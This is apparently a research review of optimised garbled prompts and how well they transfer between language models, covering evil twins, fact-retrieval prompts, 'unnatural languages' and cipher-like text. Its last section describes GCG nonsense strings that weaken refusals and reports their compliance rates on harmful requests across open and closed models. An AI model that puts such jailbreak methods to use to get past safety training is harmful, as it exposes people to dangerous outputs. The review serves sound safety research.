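| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 62 | 52–71 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 54 | 44–63 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 36 | 27–46 |

Only 71 of the 100 prompts earned the top rating even on Vicuna, the model used in the search, so GPT-4's 62 does not mean that 38% failed to transfer. GPT-4 reached 87% of Vicuna's total, GPT-3.5-turbo 89% and Claude 3 Haiku 51%. Gemini Pro did as well as Vicuna, since a gap of four prompts in 100 is well within chance.

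The totals don't show whether the same prompts worked on both models. Only 29 prompts failed on Vicuna, so at least 33 of the 62 that worked on GPT-4 must also have worked on Vicuna. So between 46% and 87% of the prompts that worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4.

These results are far stronger evidence than the six questions from Wang and colleagues. They cover 100 prompts and can be compared with the success rate on the source model, and an unrelated answer would seldom get the top rating. GPT-3.5-turbo also belongs to the same family as the first ChatGPT models. However, all the closed models in the table have since been superseded, and these results don't show how their successors would respond.

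The low score for Claude 3 Haiku is hard to interpret. Haiku may have failed to identify what the prompts were about, or it may have detected that they were garbled and replied with clarifying questions. A user might well prefer the second response, but it presumably wouldn't receive the top rating.

### English in the garbled prompts

The prompts that transferred were partly readable. The star prompt keeps "of stars" from GPT-4's guess. A garbled request to help with a hiking trip contains "what to bring" and "two-day hiking trip", and a garbled question about a car-sharing platform contains "data model for a driver on a car". Gemini Pro could answer these by inferring the request from the readable words, as a person would with a badly damaged message.

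Some of the searches produced prompts that were hardly garbled, and it's no surprise if those transfer to other models. When the original was "Calculate 7 times 5", GPT-4 guessed "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5", and the search returned that sentence unchanged. The search also made no changes to GPT-4's readable question about the meaning of "I see not the waves but the hand of God".

A search that starts from arbitrary tokens uses none of GPT-4's wording, but it still often gives good results. For "Explain what an API is", such a search found a string containing "define", "Api" and "expla", with a KL of only 0.8, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4's own guess. Melamed and colleagues could therefore find garbled prompts that work on Vicuna without GPT-4's help, though they needed it for harder requests. For a question about the tenth largest city in the world, the KL was 2.5 when the search started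 from GPT-4's guess and 23.3 when it started from arbitrary tokens.

Even the strings from arbitrary starts are often partly readable, sometimes in several languages. The string for "When were atomic weapons first used?" contains the Spanish "Cuando" (when), the English "nuclear" and most of a Russian word for "used". Melamed and colleagues also show Gemini Pro answering an optimised version of "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI." One version in the appendix includes "Hay jy problem которы vil causedə To use zou AI". "Hay" is Spanish for "there is", "которы" is most of the Russian for "which", and "vil" is Danish for "will". Someone who knew these languages could probably guess the request, and large models are trained on a great deal of text in all of them. Millière's made-up words for DALL-E 2 worked in a similar way.

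Ratings for the recognisable fragments on their own would show how much the strange tokens add.

GPT-4 was also used at every stage, to supply the starting guesses, answer the garbled prompts and rate the answers, including its own. Its ratings don't seem to favour its own answers much, since Gemini Pro received more top ratings and GPT-3.5-turbo received about the same number. The bigger worry is that the ratings may be too high or too low for every model, or for particular styles of answer. Independent human ratings of even 50 answers would have shown whether they were.

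### Large and small Pythia models

The fourteen models differ in size, design and training data, so their scores can't show which of these matters for transfer. Melamed and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on Pythia, a family of open models that saw the same training data in the same order and differ only in size. They took 100 everyday sentences, sampled 100 continuations of each, optimised a garbled prompt for each sentence on each model, and tried every prompt on all the others. They used seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. The average KLs for four of them were:

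| Optimised on | Tried on 70M | Tried on 410M | Tried on 1.4B | Tried on 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 13.29 | 22.85 | 26.58 | 28.45 |
| 410M | 16.74 | 16.17 | 21.55 | 22.53 |
| 1.4B | 17.09 | 18.85 | 18.18 | 21.38 |
| 6.9B | 17.96 | 20.88 | 22.25 | 19.72 |

Melamed and colleagues conclude that prompts from larger models transfer extremely well to smaller ones, while prompts from smaller models transfer worse to larger ones. They divide the KL divergence on the target model by the KL divergence on the source model. For prompts that go from 6.9B to 70M, the ratio is 17.96 / 19.72 = 0.91, so the prompts worked better on the target than on the model they were made for. From 70M to 6.9B, the ratio is 28.45 / 13.29 = 2.14.

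However, the KL on the 70M model is low for prompts from any source, and prompts made for that model reach 13.29. A fairer comparison is between imported prompts and the target model's own. By this measure, the KL is 4.67 higher for prompts moved from 6.9B to 70M (17.96 − 13.29) and 8.73 higher for prompts moved from 70M to 6.9B (28.45 − 19.72). The asymmetry remains but is much smaller.

Among the five models with 410 million weights or more, prompts usually lose more when moved from a larger model to a smaller one than in the other direction. For example, prompts from the 6.9B model lose 4.07 on the 1.4B model, while prompts from 1.4B lose 1.66 on 6.9B. Eight of the ten pairs show this pattern, though some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, because each average has a standard error of about 0.6. In all eleven pairs that include the 70M or the 160M model, the bigger loss is from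 small to large.

So the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that prompts from very small models transfer poorly to larger ones. This matters for Wang and colleagues, who tried substitutes from small models on much larger ones. The smallest GPT-2 has 117 million weights. GPT-3 and ChatGPT also differ from it in training data, which the Pythia experiment held fixed.

### Which tokens matter

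If garbled prompts worked because of their readable fragments, the order of their tokens might matter little. In *PROPANE*, Melamed and colleagues tested this by shuffling the tokens of each garbled Pythia prompt and each ordinary sentence, then measuring the KL between the shuffled and unshuffled versions. At every model size, shuffling changed the effect of the ordinary sentence more than that of the garbled prompt in at least 99% of the pairs. They also replaced one token at a time with a placeholder for unknown words. In garbled prompts, replacing any token except those at the end had a relatively small effect. They suggested that a few "special tokens" might determine the output just by appearing together.

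This idea has not held up well. A prompt that reproduces only part of the original's effect has less effect for shuffling to remove, so the comparison was biased. The placeholder was also a poor choice for Pythia, whose tokenizer turns it into the end-of-text token. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) recount in *Evil twins are not that evil* that the findings had changed by the time of the EMNLP paper. In that version, garbled prompts were more robust to shuffling than ordinary ones in some model families and less robust in others, and the placeholder strongly affected the garbled prompts.

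Rakotonirina and colleagues then looked more closely at what individual tokens contribute. They worked mostly with Pythia-6.9B and 208 garbled prompts of ten tokens each. Each prompt produced exactly the same continuation from the model as a passage from Wikipedia did. They deleted tokens for as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could remove at least one token from 73.2% of the prompts, and those prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average. The likely reason is that the search has to fill ten places even when fewer tokens would be enough.

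Next they replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in Pythia's training data. Some tokens had hundreds of replacements that left the continuation unchanged, which suggests that these tokens only fill a position. Half the tokens had 15 or fewer such replacements. When a token had few, they tended to be related to it in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token could hardly ever be replaced without changing the continuation, and it usually forms a natural pair with the continuation's first word.

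One garbled prompt contains "Phoenix" and ends in "effectively", and Pythia continues it with "making it the largest city in Arizona". When "Toronto" replaces "Phoenix", the continuation ends in "Canada". The tokens that affect the continuation here have their ordinary English meanings.

Token order still matters in a garbled prompt. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens, the continuation changed almost entirely. Its overlap with the original text, scored from 0 to 1, fell to 0.03 after a full shuffle and to 0.06 when the last token stayed in place. They suspect that shuffling breaks up short runs of tokens that belong together, such as the pieces of a word.

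They also ran the deletion test on the original Wikipedia passages. Almost all of the passages could lose tokens without changing the continuation, and on average 61% of the tokens could be removed. What remained often looked like a telegram or a list of unconnected words. Much of the text in ordinary prompts therefore doesn't affect a model's continuation either, which makes garbled prompts seem less unusual.

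Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, extended this kind of analysis to 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights and a small model of their own that reads whole words as tokens. They removed each token in turn and measured the resulting KL. One token usually mattered far more than the rest, and it was most often a punctuation mark. In a garbled prompt that starts "Timothy telling None display colours", removing the final exclamation mark gave a KL of 14.04, while removing "Timothy" gave 2.55.

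Without a final full stop or exclamation mark, a model tends to finish the sentence instead of starting a new one. This changes the continuation whatever the prompt is about, so the result above is easy to overinterpret. The same thing happened with the ordinary sentence "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." Removing the full stop gave a KL of 17.82, and removing "Bob" gave 1.07.

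The garbled prompts differed from ordinary ones in other ways. They contained more tokens that were rare in the training data, and a simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart with high accuracy from a small number of the model's activations at the last token. Two prompts can therefore lead to similar outputs even though the model processes them differently.

Both studies examined prompts on the models that had produced them, so neither shows which tokens cause transfer. An earlier experiment on factual questions comes closer to showing this.

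### Prompts that retrieve facts

In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) used AutoPrompt to find strings that make a model complete a fact. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. For each relation, AutoPrompt searched for five tokens that would make the model answer "Florence" when given "Dante", and the same five tokens had to work for other people. The researchers tested 41 relations and 25,358 facts on fifteen open models, the largest of which, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion weights. To keep the comparison fair, they used only answers that were in every model's vocabulary.

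The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the models:

| Target model | Its own optimised prompts | Prompts from BERT-base | Prompts written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.09 | 50.09 | 34.82 |
| RoBERTa-large | 44.12 | 37.79 | 31.63 |
| BART-base | 39.63 | 28.98 | 22.95 |
| T5-large | 42.00 | 32.32 | 28.21 |
| GPT-2 medium | 18.59 | 14.38 | 13.74 |

The prompts from BERT-base lost accuracy on the other four models but still did better than the human prompts. Those from T5-large transferred much worse, scoring 42.00% on T5-large itself and 20.83% on BERT-base, well below the human prompts there. Transfer between two models can evidently be decent in one direction and poor in the other.

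A control that always names the most common object for each relation would be right 26.91% of the time, although it requires knowing that object in advance. Prompts from BERT-base did about as well, averaging 26.87% across all fifteen models. Some of the transferred accuracy may therefore come from prompts that steer a model towards a common answer of the right kind, such as a large city, without conveying the relation very precisely.

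Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that prompts from larger source models tended to lose more accuracy on other models, compared with the target model's own prompts. The correlation between source model size and loss was 0.6. The researchers have no explanation for it, and their models differed in design and training data as well as size. Among the Pythia models, the same trend appeared only in the five with 410 million weights or more.

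Using two models in the search could improve transfer, depending on the pair. When BERT-base proposed replacement tokens and T5-large chose among them, the average accuracy over the fifteen models rose from 26.87% to 29.48%. But when T5-large proposed the tokens and GPT-2 medium chose, the average was only 15.98%, worse than with either model alone.

The researchers looked for features that might explain why prompts from BERT-base and T5-large together transferred better. One hypothesis was that real English words transfer better than invented compounds such as "slalomgraphers", which another model's tokenizer may split differently. Real words made up 86.0% of the joint prompts, compared with 81.7% for BERT-base alone and 71.9% for T5-large alone. The joint prompts were also somewhat less sensitive to shuffling than those from BERT-base, and they depended less on their last token.

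The figures for real words fit the idea that readable English helps a prompt transfer, except for the prompts that BERT-base and GPT-2 medium produced together. These had the highest share of real words, 88.6%, but their average accuracy was 26.99%, almost the same as for prompts from BERT-base alone.

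## Unreadable text from which models still recover content

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for garbled strings that a model can turn back into the original text. This condition is stricter than the one for evil twins, which only have to make a model give the same answers as an ordinary prompt. The researchers call their strings "unnatural languages" and argue that many models, including closed ones, can understand them.

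### Strings that translate back

For an original text S, the search looks for the string x that maximises

sum over M and t of ln P_M(S | x, t)

where t is a request to reconstruct the original, such as an instruction to translate x into natural language, and P_M(S | x, t) is the probability that model M replies with S. Two open chat models guided the search: Mistral-7B-Instruct (version 0.1), from 2023, and Vicuna-7B (version 1.5), the source model for the evil twins.

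The search works much like GCG, except that it starts from the words of S, shuffled and mixed with exclamation marks. Both models propose single-token swaps. The program converts each candidate to plain text so that both models can score it, then keeps the candidate with the highest combined score.

A search that starts with all the original words and rewards strings from which the original can be recovered is unlikely to discard those words. The garbled version of "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms" begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do)", but it contains every word and number of the original. A sentence about a company's new sustainable packaging initiative became a string with the French "nouvelles" (new) and the German "packstoff" (packaging material).

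Some of the apparent noise may also be useful. "Algebra" suits a maths problem, and the packaging string contains "sentence", "grammar" and "Parse", which suit a request to reconstruct a sentence. These could be coincidences, but the search would keep such words if they helped. Either way, *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), a summary by NUS Computing, part of the university where much of the work took place, is wrong to say the strings contain no recognisable words.

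### Questions about garbled text

Duan and colleagues then gave models a garbled text with a question in plain English. One set of 100 texts contained facts about invented people and companies, so that models could not answer from memory. The other contained 100 of the easier problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The control was the shuffled text with exclamation marks from which the search had started. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the two source models first:

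| Model | Facts: natural | Facts: shuffled | Facts: garbled | Maths: natural | Maths: shuffled | Maths: garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 40 | 86 | 63 | 12 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
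| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |

The five models that were not used in the search averaged 80% on the facts and 54% on the maths. (NUS Computing reports 61.6% as the accuracy on maths, but that figure is the score on garbled text as a percentage of the score on natural text.) Shuffled words alone gave 54% and 27%, so the search added about 26 points on the facts and 28 on the maths.

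The factual questions are a weaker test than the maths problems, because a question like "Which company launched a new sustainable packaging initiative?" asks only for a name, and a string usually contains just one plausible name. Solving the maths problems requires more of the original structure, though not always all of it. A model that mistakes five starfish with seven arms each for seven starfish with five arms each will still get the total number of arms right.

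The gain on the maths problems also depends on the set-up. When Duan and colleagues sent the garbled text first and the question in a second message, the average gain over shuffled words fell to 18 points. For GPT-3.5 the gain was 11 points, a difference small enough to be chance on a test of 100 problems.

On the maths problems, Llama-3-70B kept three quarters of its natural-text score and the two OpenAI models more than half, while the source models, Mistral and Vicuna, kept about half and a third respectively. This suggests that the strings are not in a code private to the source models, and that general reading ability matters more than whether a model guided the search. When tested on facts, however, Mistral and Vicuna scored at least 20 points more than Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which are only slightly larger, so the strings seem to be partly tailored to their source models.

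### Training on garbled instructions

In these tests, the English question can reveal information missing from the garbled text. The garbled version of "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week" has lost the word "increased", but a question about how much the price rose would reveal that it went up. A training experiment avoids this problem by using garbled text only in training and ordinary English in the test.

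Duan and colleagues used LIMA, a collection of 1,000 instructions with good answers. The instructions were too long for the search, so the researchers had GPT-4 shorten them. They then garbled the shortened instructions, left the answers unchanged, and trained three base models on the result. Base models have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers trained other copies on the readable shortened instructions, on random tokens, and on answers with no instruction.

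They compared the trained models using AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4o sees two models' answers to an ordinary instruction and picks the better one. The length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, and a 50% win rate means the two models are equally good. Models trained on garbled instructions beat those trained on readable ones 49.78% of the time for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B. These figures average 49.71%, although the paper's results section gives 48.82%.

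A model that could extract no meaning from the garbled instructions would have learned to write good answers but not to connect them to a request. The result therefore adds to the prompting tests by showing that the garbled text worked as an instruction during training and that what the models learned from it carried over to ordinary English.

How much they learned from it is less clear, because models also learn a lot from the answers alone. This shows in the average scores on MixEval, a collection of questions with known correct answers:

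| Base model | Readable instructions | Garbled instructions | No instructions | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7% | 54.7% | 51.6% | 49.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5% | 60.5% | 58.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.0% | 74.8% | 63.1% | 62.7% |

For the two smaller models, garbled instructions were only two or three points better than none. The benefit is clear for Llama-3-70B, at nearly 12 points. But the experiment did not include a model trained on shuffled instructions, so it is unclear whether the search helped or whether the original words in any order would have done as well.

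A second training experiment tested models on garbled maths problems. Those trained on garbled problems solved 31.8% of the test problems on average, compared with 20.6% for those trained on the readable versions. This improvement would be expected if the strings are all damaged in similar ways.

### Keywords and their order

Duan and colleagues think that a model ignores the noise, picks out the keywords, and then works out how they fit together. To test the first part, they removed each token in turn and measured its importance as

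I(x_i) = ‖h(x) − h(x without x_i)‖

where h is the list of activations in the model's last layer at the last token, and the bars stand for the distance between the two lists. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tokens that also appear in the original text were mostly among the more important ones, and the other tokens mostly had little effect.

The evidence about word order is thinner. One of the originals reads "Brandon sold 86 geckos last year. He sold twice that many the year before." With the noise removed, the garbled version is "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He". NUS Computing explains that the model can use a question about how many geckos Brandon sold the year before to work out how these words belong together. A person would solve the puzzle the same way.

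To look for this inside the model, Duan and colleagues compared activations for the garbled and original text while adding the question one token at a time. The activations became more alike, especially at words related to the text. Some of this increase in similarity is inevitable because both inputs now end in the same question. They also converted activations from the middle of the model into words. For the gecko problem, the result was "brandon He sold he 86 sold twice", which is closer to the original order, but the other example they show is barely more ordered than the garbled input.

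They also argue that their strings contain more than keywords. To test this, they kept only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of the original tokens, in the original order. With 70% of the tokens, Llama-3-70B solved 24% of the maths problems, compared with 75% from the garbled strings. However, the 70% version of the starfish problem is unsolvable because it omits the number 14, while the garbled string still has every number. A fairer comparison would delete the gibberish from the garbled strings and keep all the surviving words.

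The readable words evidently carry much of the content. The best evidence is in the paper's discussion of limitations, where Duan and colleagues report that performance was "significantly sub-optimal" when they started the search without the original words and barred it from using them. They give no figures.

### Unusual characters

In *À la recherche du sens perdu*, Erziev (2025) rewrote one harmless instruction, "say abracadabra", in unusual characters, without using gradients or a source model. The rewriting used up to 4,342 schemes, each of which replaces every ordinary character with a fixed substitute. Each model received the rewritten instruction once on its own and once after the word "decipher". A program counted the instruction as understood if the reply contained a word fewer than four single-character edits away from "abracadabra".

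| Closed model | Version | Schemes tried | Understood on its own | Understood after "decipher" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 4,342 | 301 (6.9%) | 1,299 (29.9%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 4,342 | 177 (4.1%) | 277 (6.4%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 4,342 | 93 (2.1%) | 144 (3.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 4,342 | 90 (2.1%) | 449 (10.3%) |
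| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1,416 | 14 (1.0%) | 13 (0.9%) |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 4,342 | 3 (0.1%) | 15 (0.3%) |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 990 | 5 (0.5%) | 16 (1.6%) |

Because of cost and usage limits, Erziev did not try every scheme on GPT-4o and o1-mini. Two small open models, Phi-3.5 mini and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, could not recover the content of text in any of the schemes.

Most of the percentages are low, but a model would almost never reply "abracadabra" to a line of symbols by chance, and nothing else in the prompt could reveal the answer. However, "abracadabra" is a famous word, so a model that had decoded only a few letters might guess the rest. An invented word would have been a stricter test.

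Erziev observes that different models tend to understand different schemes, even within one family, but the counts suggest a good deal of overlap among Claude models. Without the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood 6.9% of all schemes. It understood about 72% of those that worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku (65 of 90) and the same share of those that worked on the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (128 of 177), about ten times its overall rate.

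The proposed explanation is that a model may treat such text as a substitution cipher, a code in which each letter always has the same replacement. Computers store a character as one to four bytes, and many tokenizers work on bytes, so they may split a single rare character into several pieces. In each scheme, some of these pieces are the same for every letter, while others vary with the letter. The model may ignore the constant pieces, as it can ignore exclamation marks placed between the letters of a word, and treat the others as the cipher.

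Erziev calls this "pure speculation" and doubts that tokenization is the whole explanation. The idea is hard to check because the models that do best are closed and some of their tokenizers are secret. Some informal support comes from DeepSeek-R1, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It mentioned a substitution cipher in its reasoning and then decoded the message.

If the explanation is right, the models are breaking simple codes. A person with a table of character codes could recover the same message, and nobody had used a search to fit the text to a particular model.

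### Hidden vocabulary or repair?

A model can repair damaged text when enough of the original survives to infer the rest. A token in a hidden vocabulary would have an effect that neither its spelling nor its context explains. Daras and Dimakis claimed that DALL-E 2's made-up words have such effects.

Some closed models could already repair badly damaged text in 2023. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambled the letters of every word in recent news sentences, which also changes how a tokenizer splits them. GPT-4 restored the sentences almost perfectly, reducing the number of single-character edits needed to reach the original by 95%. The researchers also asked multiple-choice questions about scrambled news and calculated

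(scrambled − substituted) / (original − substituted)

where each term is the model's accuracy with that version of the text. In the substituted version, random letters replace the real ones, so that score shows how well a model can guess without the information. GPT-4 scored 87.8%, while the other models lost much more of their performance when the scrambling was complete.

Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, gives two reasons why language models cope well with words whose inner letters are scrambled: few English words become identical when scrambled, and those that do, such as "form" and "from", usually occur in very different contexts. Models have more trouble with new words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports that when Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced a single word with a newly coined near-synonym,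 machine translation quality fell by nearly half on average.

Other studies of garbled prompts also suggest that models read them in the ordinary way rather than as a secret code. Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted and replaced tokens in their garbled prompts, and also labelled the tokens as important or unimportant after seeing the continuation. The tokens they labelled important had a median of 2 replacements that left the continuation unchanged, compared with 15 for the others. People can therefore tell to some extent which tokens matter, at least when they know the result.

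Melamed and colleagues found that garbled and ordinary prompts produce distinguishable activations. To test whether garbled prompts work through a separate mechanism, they set the most distinctive activations to zero. If garbled prompts had one, their output should have changed more than that of ordinary prompts, but in most layers the difference was small.

None of these experiments directly separates a hidden vocabulary from repair. One could do so with the strings from Duan and colleagues, by sorting the tokens of each string into recognisable remains of the original (including word fragments and translations) and strange tokens. Several models would then try to reconstruct the original from four versions:

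| Version | Expected result if models repair text | Expected result if strange tokens have meanings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole string | good | good |
| Recognisable remains only, in the same order | about as good | worse |
| Remains, with random tokens in place of the strange ones | about as good | worse |
| Strange tokens only | failure | partial success |

The original texts should describe invented facts, and the request should contain none of their words. If a strange token seems to have an effect, the next step would be to test whether it has the same effect in new sentences.

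A more convincing example of a hidden meaning involves an ordinary English word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open model from Google, and trained only the word's embedding until asking for an answer with that word produced a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, its list included "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions made the replies much shorter.

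"Lack" is spelled correctly, so there is no misspelling to correct, and few people would understand "a lack answer" as a request for a short one. The researchers call it a "machine-only synonym", though they describe the experiment as informal. The word suggests that something is missing, so its effect is not completely mysterious. Gemma's list also included "absence" and "no". Comparing all three words with random nouns in the same sentence would show how unusual "lack" is.

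## Nonsense strings and refusals: the transfer claim and the tests that limited it

The garbled prompts in the earlier experiments had to convey the request itself. A string that weakens refusals only has to make a safety-trained model comply, because the harmful request next to it is in plain English. The ability to repair damaged text therefore does little to explain why such a string would work on a second model.

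Zou and colleagues (2023) found that nonsense strings optimised on the open Vicuna models weakened refusals in ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, and did so far more often in OpenAI's models than in Claude. These are the shares of 388 harmful requests, none of them used in the search, with which each model complied:

| Model | No string | Better of two strings from Vicuna | At least one of several strings |
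|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023 version) | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The third column gives the rate for the more successful of two strings. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of several strings worked on it. Some of those strings came from a search that also used Guanaco, a second family of open models. By that count, Claude Instant 1 complied about as often as GPT-4, while Claude 2 still hardly ever complied. PaLM 2, the model behind Bard at the time, gave varying answers, and the researchers counted a success if any of the answers they sampled was harmful.

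### Thirteen open models

These results led many people to believe that such strings work on almost any model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested that belief in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, using 13 open chat models with 2 to 13 billion weights. They ran the GCG search on the same three sets of source models as Zou and colleagues: the smaller Vicuna alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and both Vicunas plus two Guanaco models. They generated three strings from each set, added them to 25 harmful requests, and sent the combined prompts to all 13 models.

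Their measure is the gain over sending the request without a string:

gain = max(0, harmful answers with the string − harmful answers without it)

Both terms are percentages of the 25 requests, so one extra harmful answer adds 4 percentage points. The subtraction matters because some chat models give harmful answers even without the string. Koala-7B, for example, did so for 32% of such requests. Llama-Guard, an open model that classifies answers as harmful or harmless, scored the responses. On a sample of 256 answers, its agreement with human judgement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

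The measure slightly favours the strings because it turns negative differences into zero, so chance can push an average above zero but not below it. The researchers also didn't test random strings, so the gain includes any compliance that a random string would have caused. Both choices make transfer easier to find, so the mostly negative results are more convincing.

Strings from the two sets of source models that contained only Vicuna models affected Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, and strings from two of the three sets affected MPT-7B, another open model. Strings did not transfer reliably to OpenChat-3.5-7B, an exception among the less heavily safety-trained models. On six models (two each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families), the average gain was close to zero for every set of source models.

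Meade and colleagues call transfer consistent if a string made on one set of source models works on most other models. GCG did not meet that standard, and neither did two other automated methods, one that needs no gradients and another, AutoDAN, that writes fluent text. When the researchers repeated an earlier experiment with AutoDAN, the texts made on Vicuna-7B worked in 47% of attempts on that model, 97% on Guanaco-7B and 0% on Llama 2 7B. These are raw rates, and Guanaco may have answered some of the requests anyway, but success on the source model evidently did not reliably predict success on other models.

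Strings also failed to transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, in either direction, although the two models share a tokenizer. This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because the strings made on the 13B model barely worked there either. Their average gain on it was 4 points, or 3 extra harmful answers in 75 attempts. Two of the three strings produced no harmful answers, so the third must have produced them all. Strings that fail on the 13B model have no effect to carry over to the 7B model. And if a search aimed directly at the 13B model seldom succeeds, strings made on the 7B model can be expected to fail there too.

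Effective strings for Llama 2 do exist. Zou and colleagues reported one, made on the 7B model, that worked on that model for 84% of new requests. Meade and colleagues claim that most runs of the search don't find a string that transfers to models like Llama 2, but they don't claim that no string can.

The researchers also tried their strings on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as they stood by 2024. Strings transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo, as they had in 2023, but had little effect on GPT-4. The researchers put these results in an appendix for two reasons. OpenAI might have patched the models against such strings, since Zou and colleagues had told the companies about their findings before publication, and outsiders cannot see which filters and standing instructions surround a closed model.

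With a sample of only 25 requests, a string that works on one request in fifty would probably produce no successes, so "close to zero" is consistent with a low rate of transfer. For the strings the researchers tried, though, the result does rule out rates similar to those from 2023.

### Preference optimisation and fine-tuning

The six models that resisted transfer had all gone through preference optimisation for safety, and the other seven had not. Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, making it more likely to produce the answer that people, or another model used in their place, preferred. Supervised fine-tuning is simpler and trains a model to imitate good answers to requests, some of which are refusals.

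Fine-tuning alone can make a model look safe. The table shows the average share of harmful answers across five collections of requests, with no nonsense string added to the requests. The figures come from an earlier version of *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024).

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | preference optimisation | 0.0% |
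| Starling-7B-beta | preference optimisation | 1.0% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | fine-tuning on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.2% |
| Saferpaca-7B | fine-tuning on general instructions plus safety examples | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign-7B | fine-tuning on answers that a model wrote under human guidelines | 4.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | fine-tuning on answers from a larger chat model | 12.0% |
| Koala-7B | fine-tuning on answers from larger chat models | 20.4% |

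DistilLlama2 is safer than Starling by this test. The difference appeared only when the researchers ran the search on each model directly. At an early stage, the strings had gained 40 points or more on the fine-tuned models but nothing on Llama 2 or Starling.

Strings made elsewhere transferred better to fine-tuned models too. For each target, Meade and colleagues reported the best result from 21 sets of source models, leaving out the target itself. Koala and Saferpaca showed a lot of transfer, while Llama 2 7B and Starling showed almost none. Taking the best of 21 exaggerates what an outsider could expect from any one source model, so the near-zero results for Llama 2 and Starling are striking. (The researchers regard a gain of about 20 points on another model as large, since most strings gained about 50 points or less even on their source model.)

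DistilLlama2, the most informative case, was trained on the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat, starting from the same base model. It learned to refuse almost perfectly but did not learn to resist optimised strings. A low rate of harmful answers to ordinary requests is therefore little evidence that a model will resist such strings.

It is less clear that preference optimisation causes this resistance. The developers of several resistant models had also hired people to attack them and used the results to improve safety, and the models' training data differed too. Only one comparison in the study held these factors constant. It used two copies of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on the same data, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with DPO, a common form of preference optimisation. Strings worked about as quickly and as often on both.

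Meade and colleagues suspect that this model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work well. They may be right, but a controlled comparison that finds no difference is a good reason for caution. The results support the claim that Llama 2, Gemma and Starling were hard targets, but not that preference optimisation alone makes a model resistant. The researchers accept that data and scale may matter as well.

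The strings made for fine-tuned models also usually weakened refusals of requests that the search had not used, including requests on quite different subjects. The effect was smaller on one collection but still present.

### How both results can be right

The two studies reached different conclusions mainly because they tested different models, so they disagree less than they appear to. Meade and colleagues checked this by repeating part of the 2023 experiment with its original procedure and counting method. They got rates similar to the published ones for both Vicuna models, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B. For Llama 2 7B, for which the 2023 study had not reported a transfer result, they got zero. If the counting method had caused the disagreement, Llama 2 should have looked vulnerable too.

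Some of the high rates from 2023 are also weak evidence that the strings can overcome safety training. Zou and colleagues reported nearly 100% on Pythia-12B, an open model trained to continue text but not to refuse requests. GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target too, because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

How large the transfer looks still depends on whether a paper reports the best string or the average. For open models, Zou and colleagues reported the best of three strings, whereas the main results from Meade and colleagues are averages over three. If three strings had success rates of 60%, 10% and 5% on a target, the best would be 60% and the average 25%. The best rate matters to someone who can try all the strings and keep the most successful one, while the average is more useful for estimating what one run of the search will produce.

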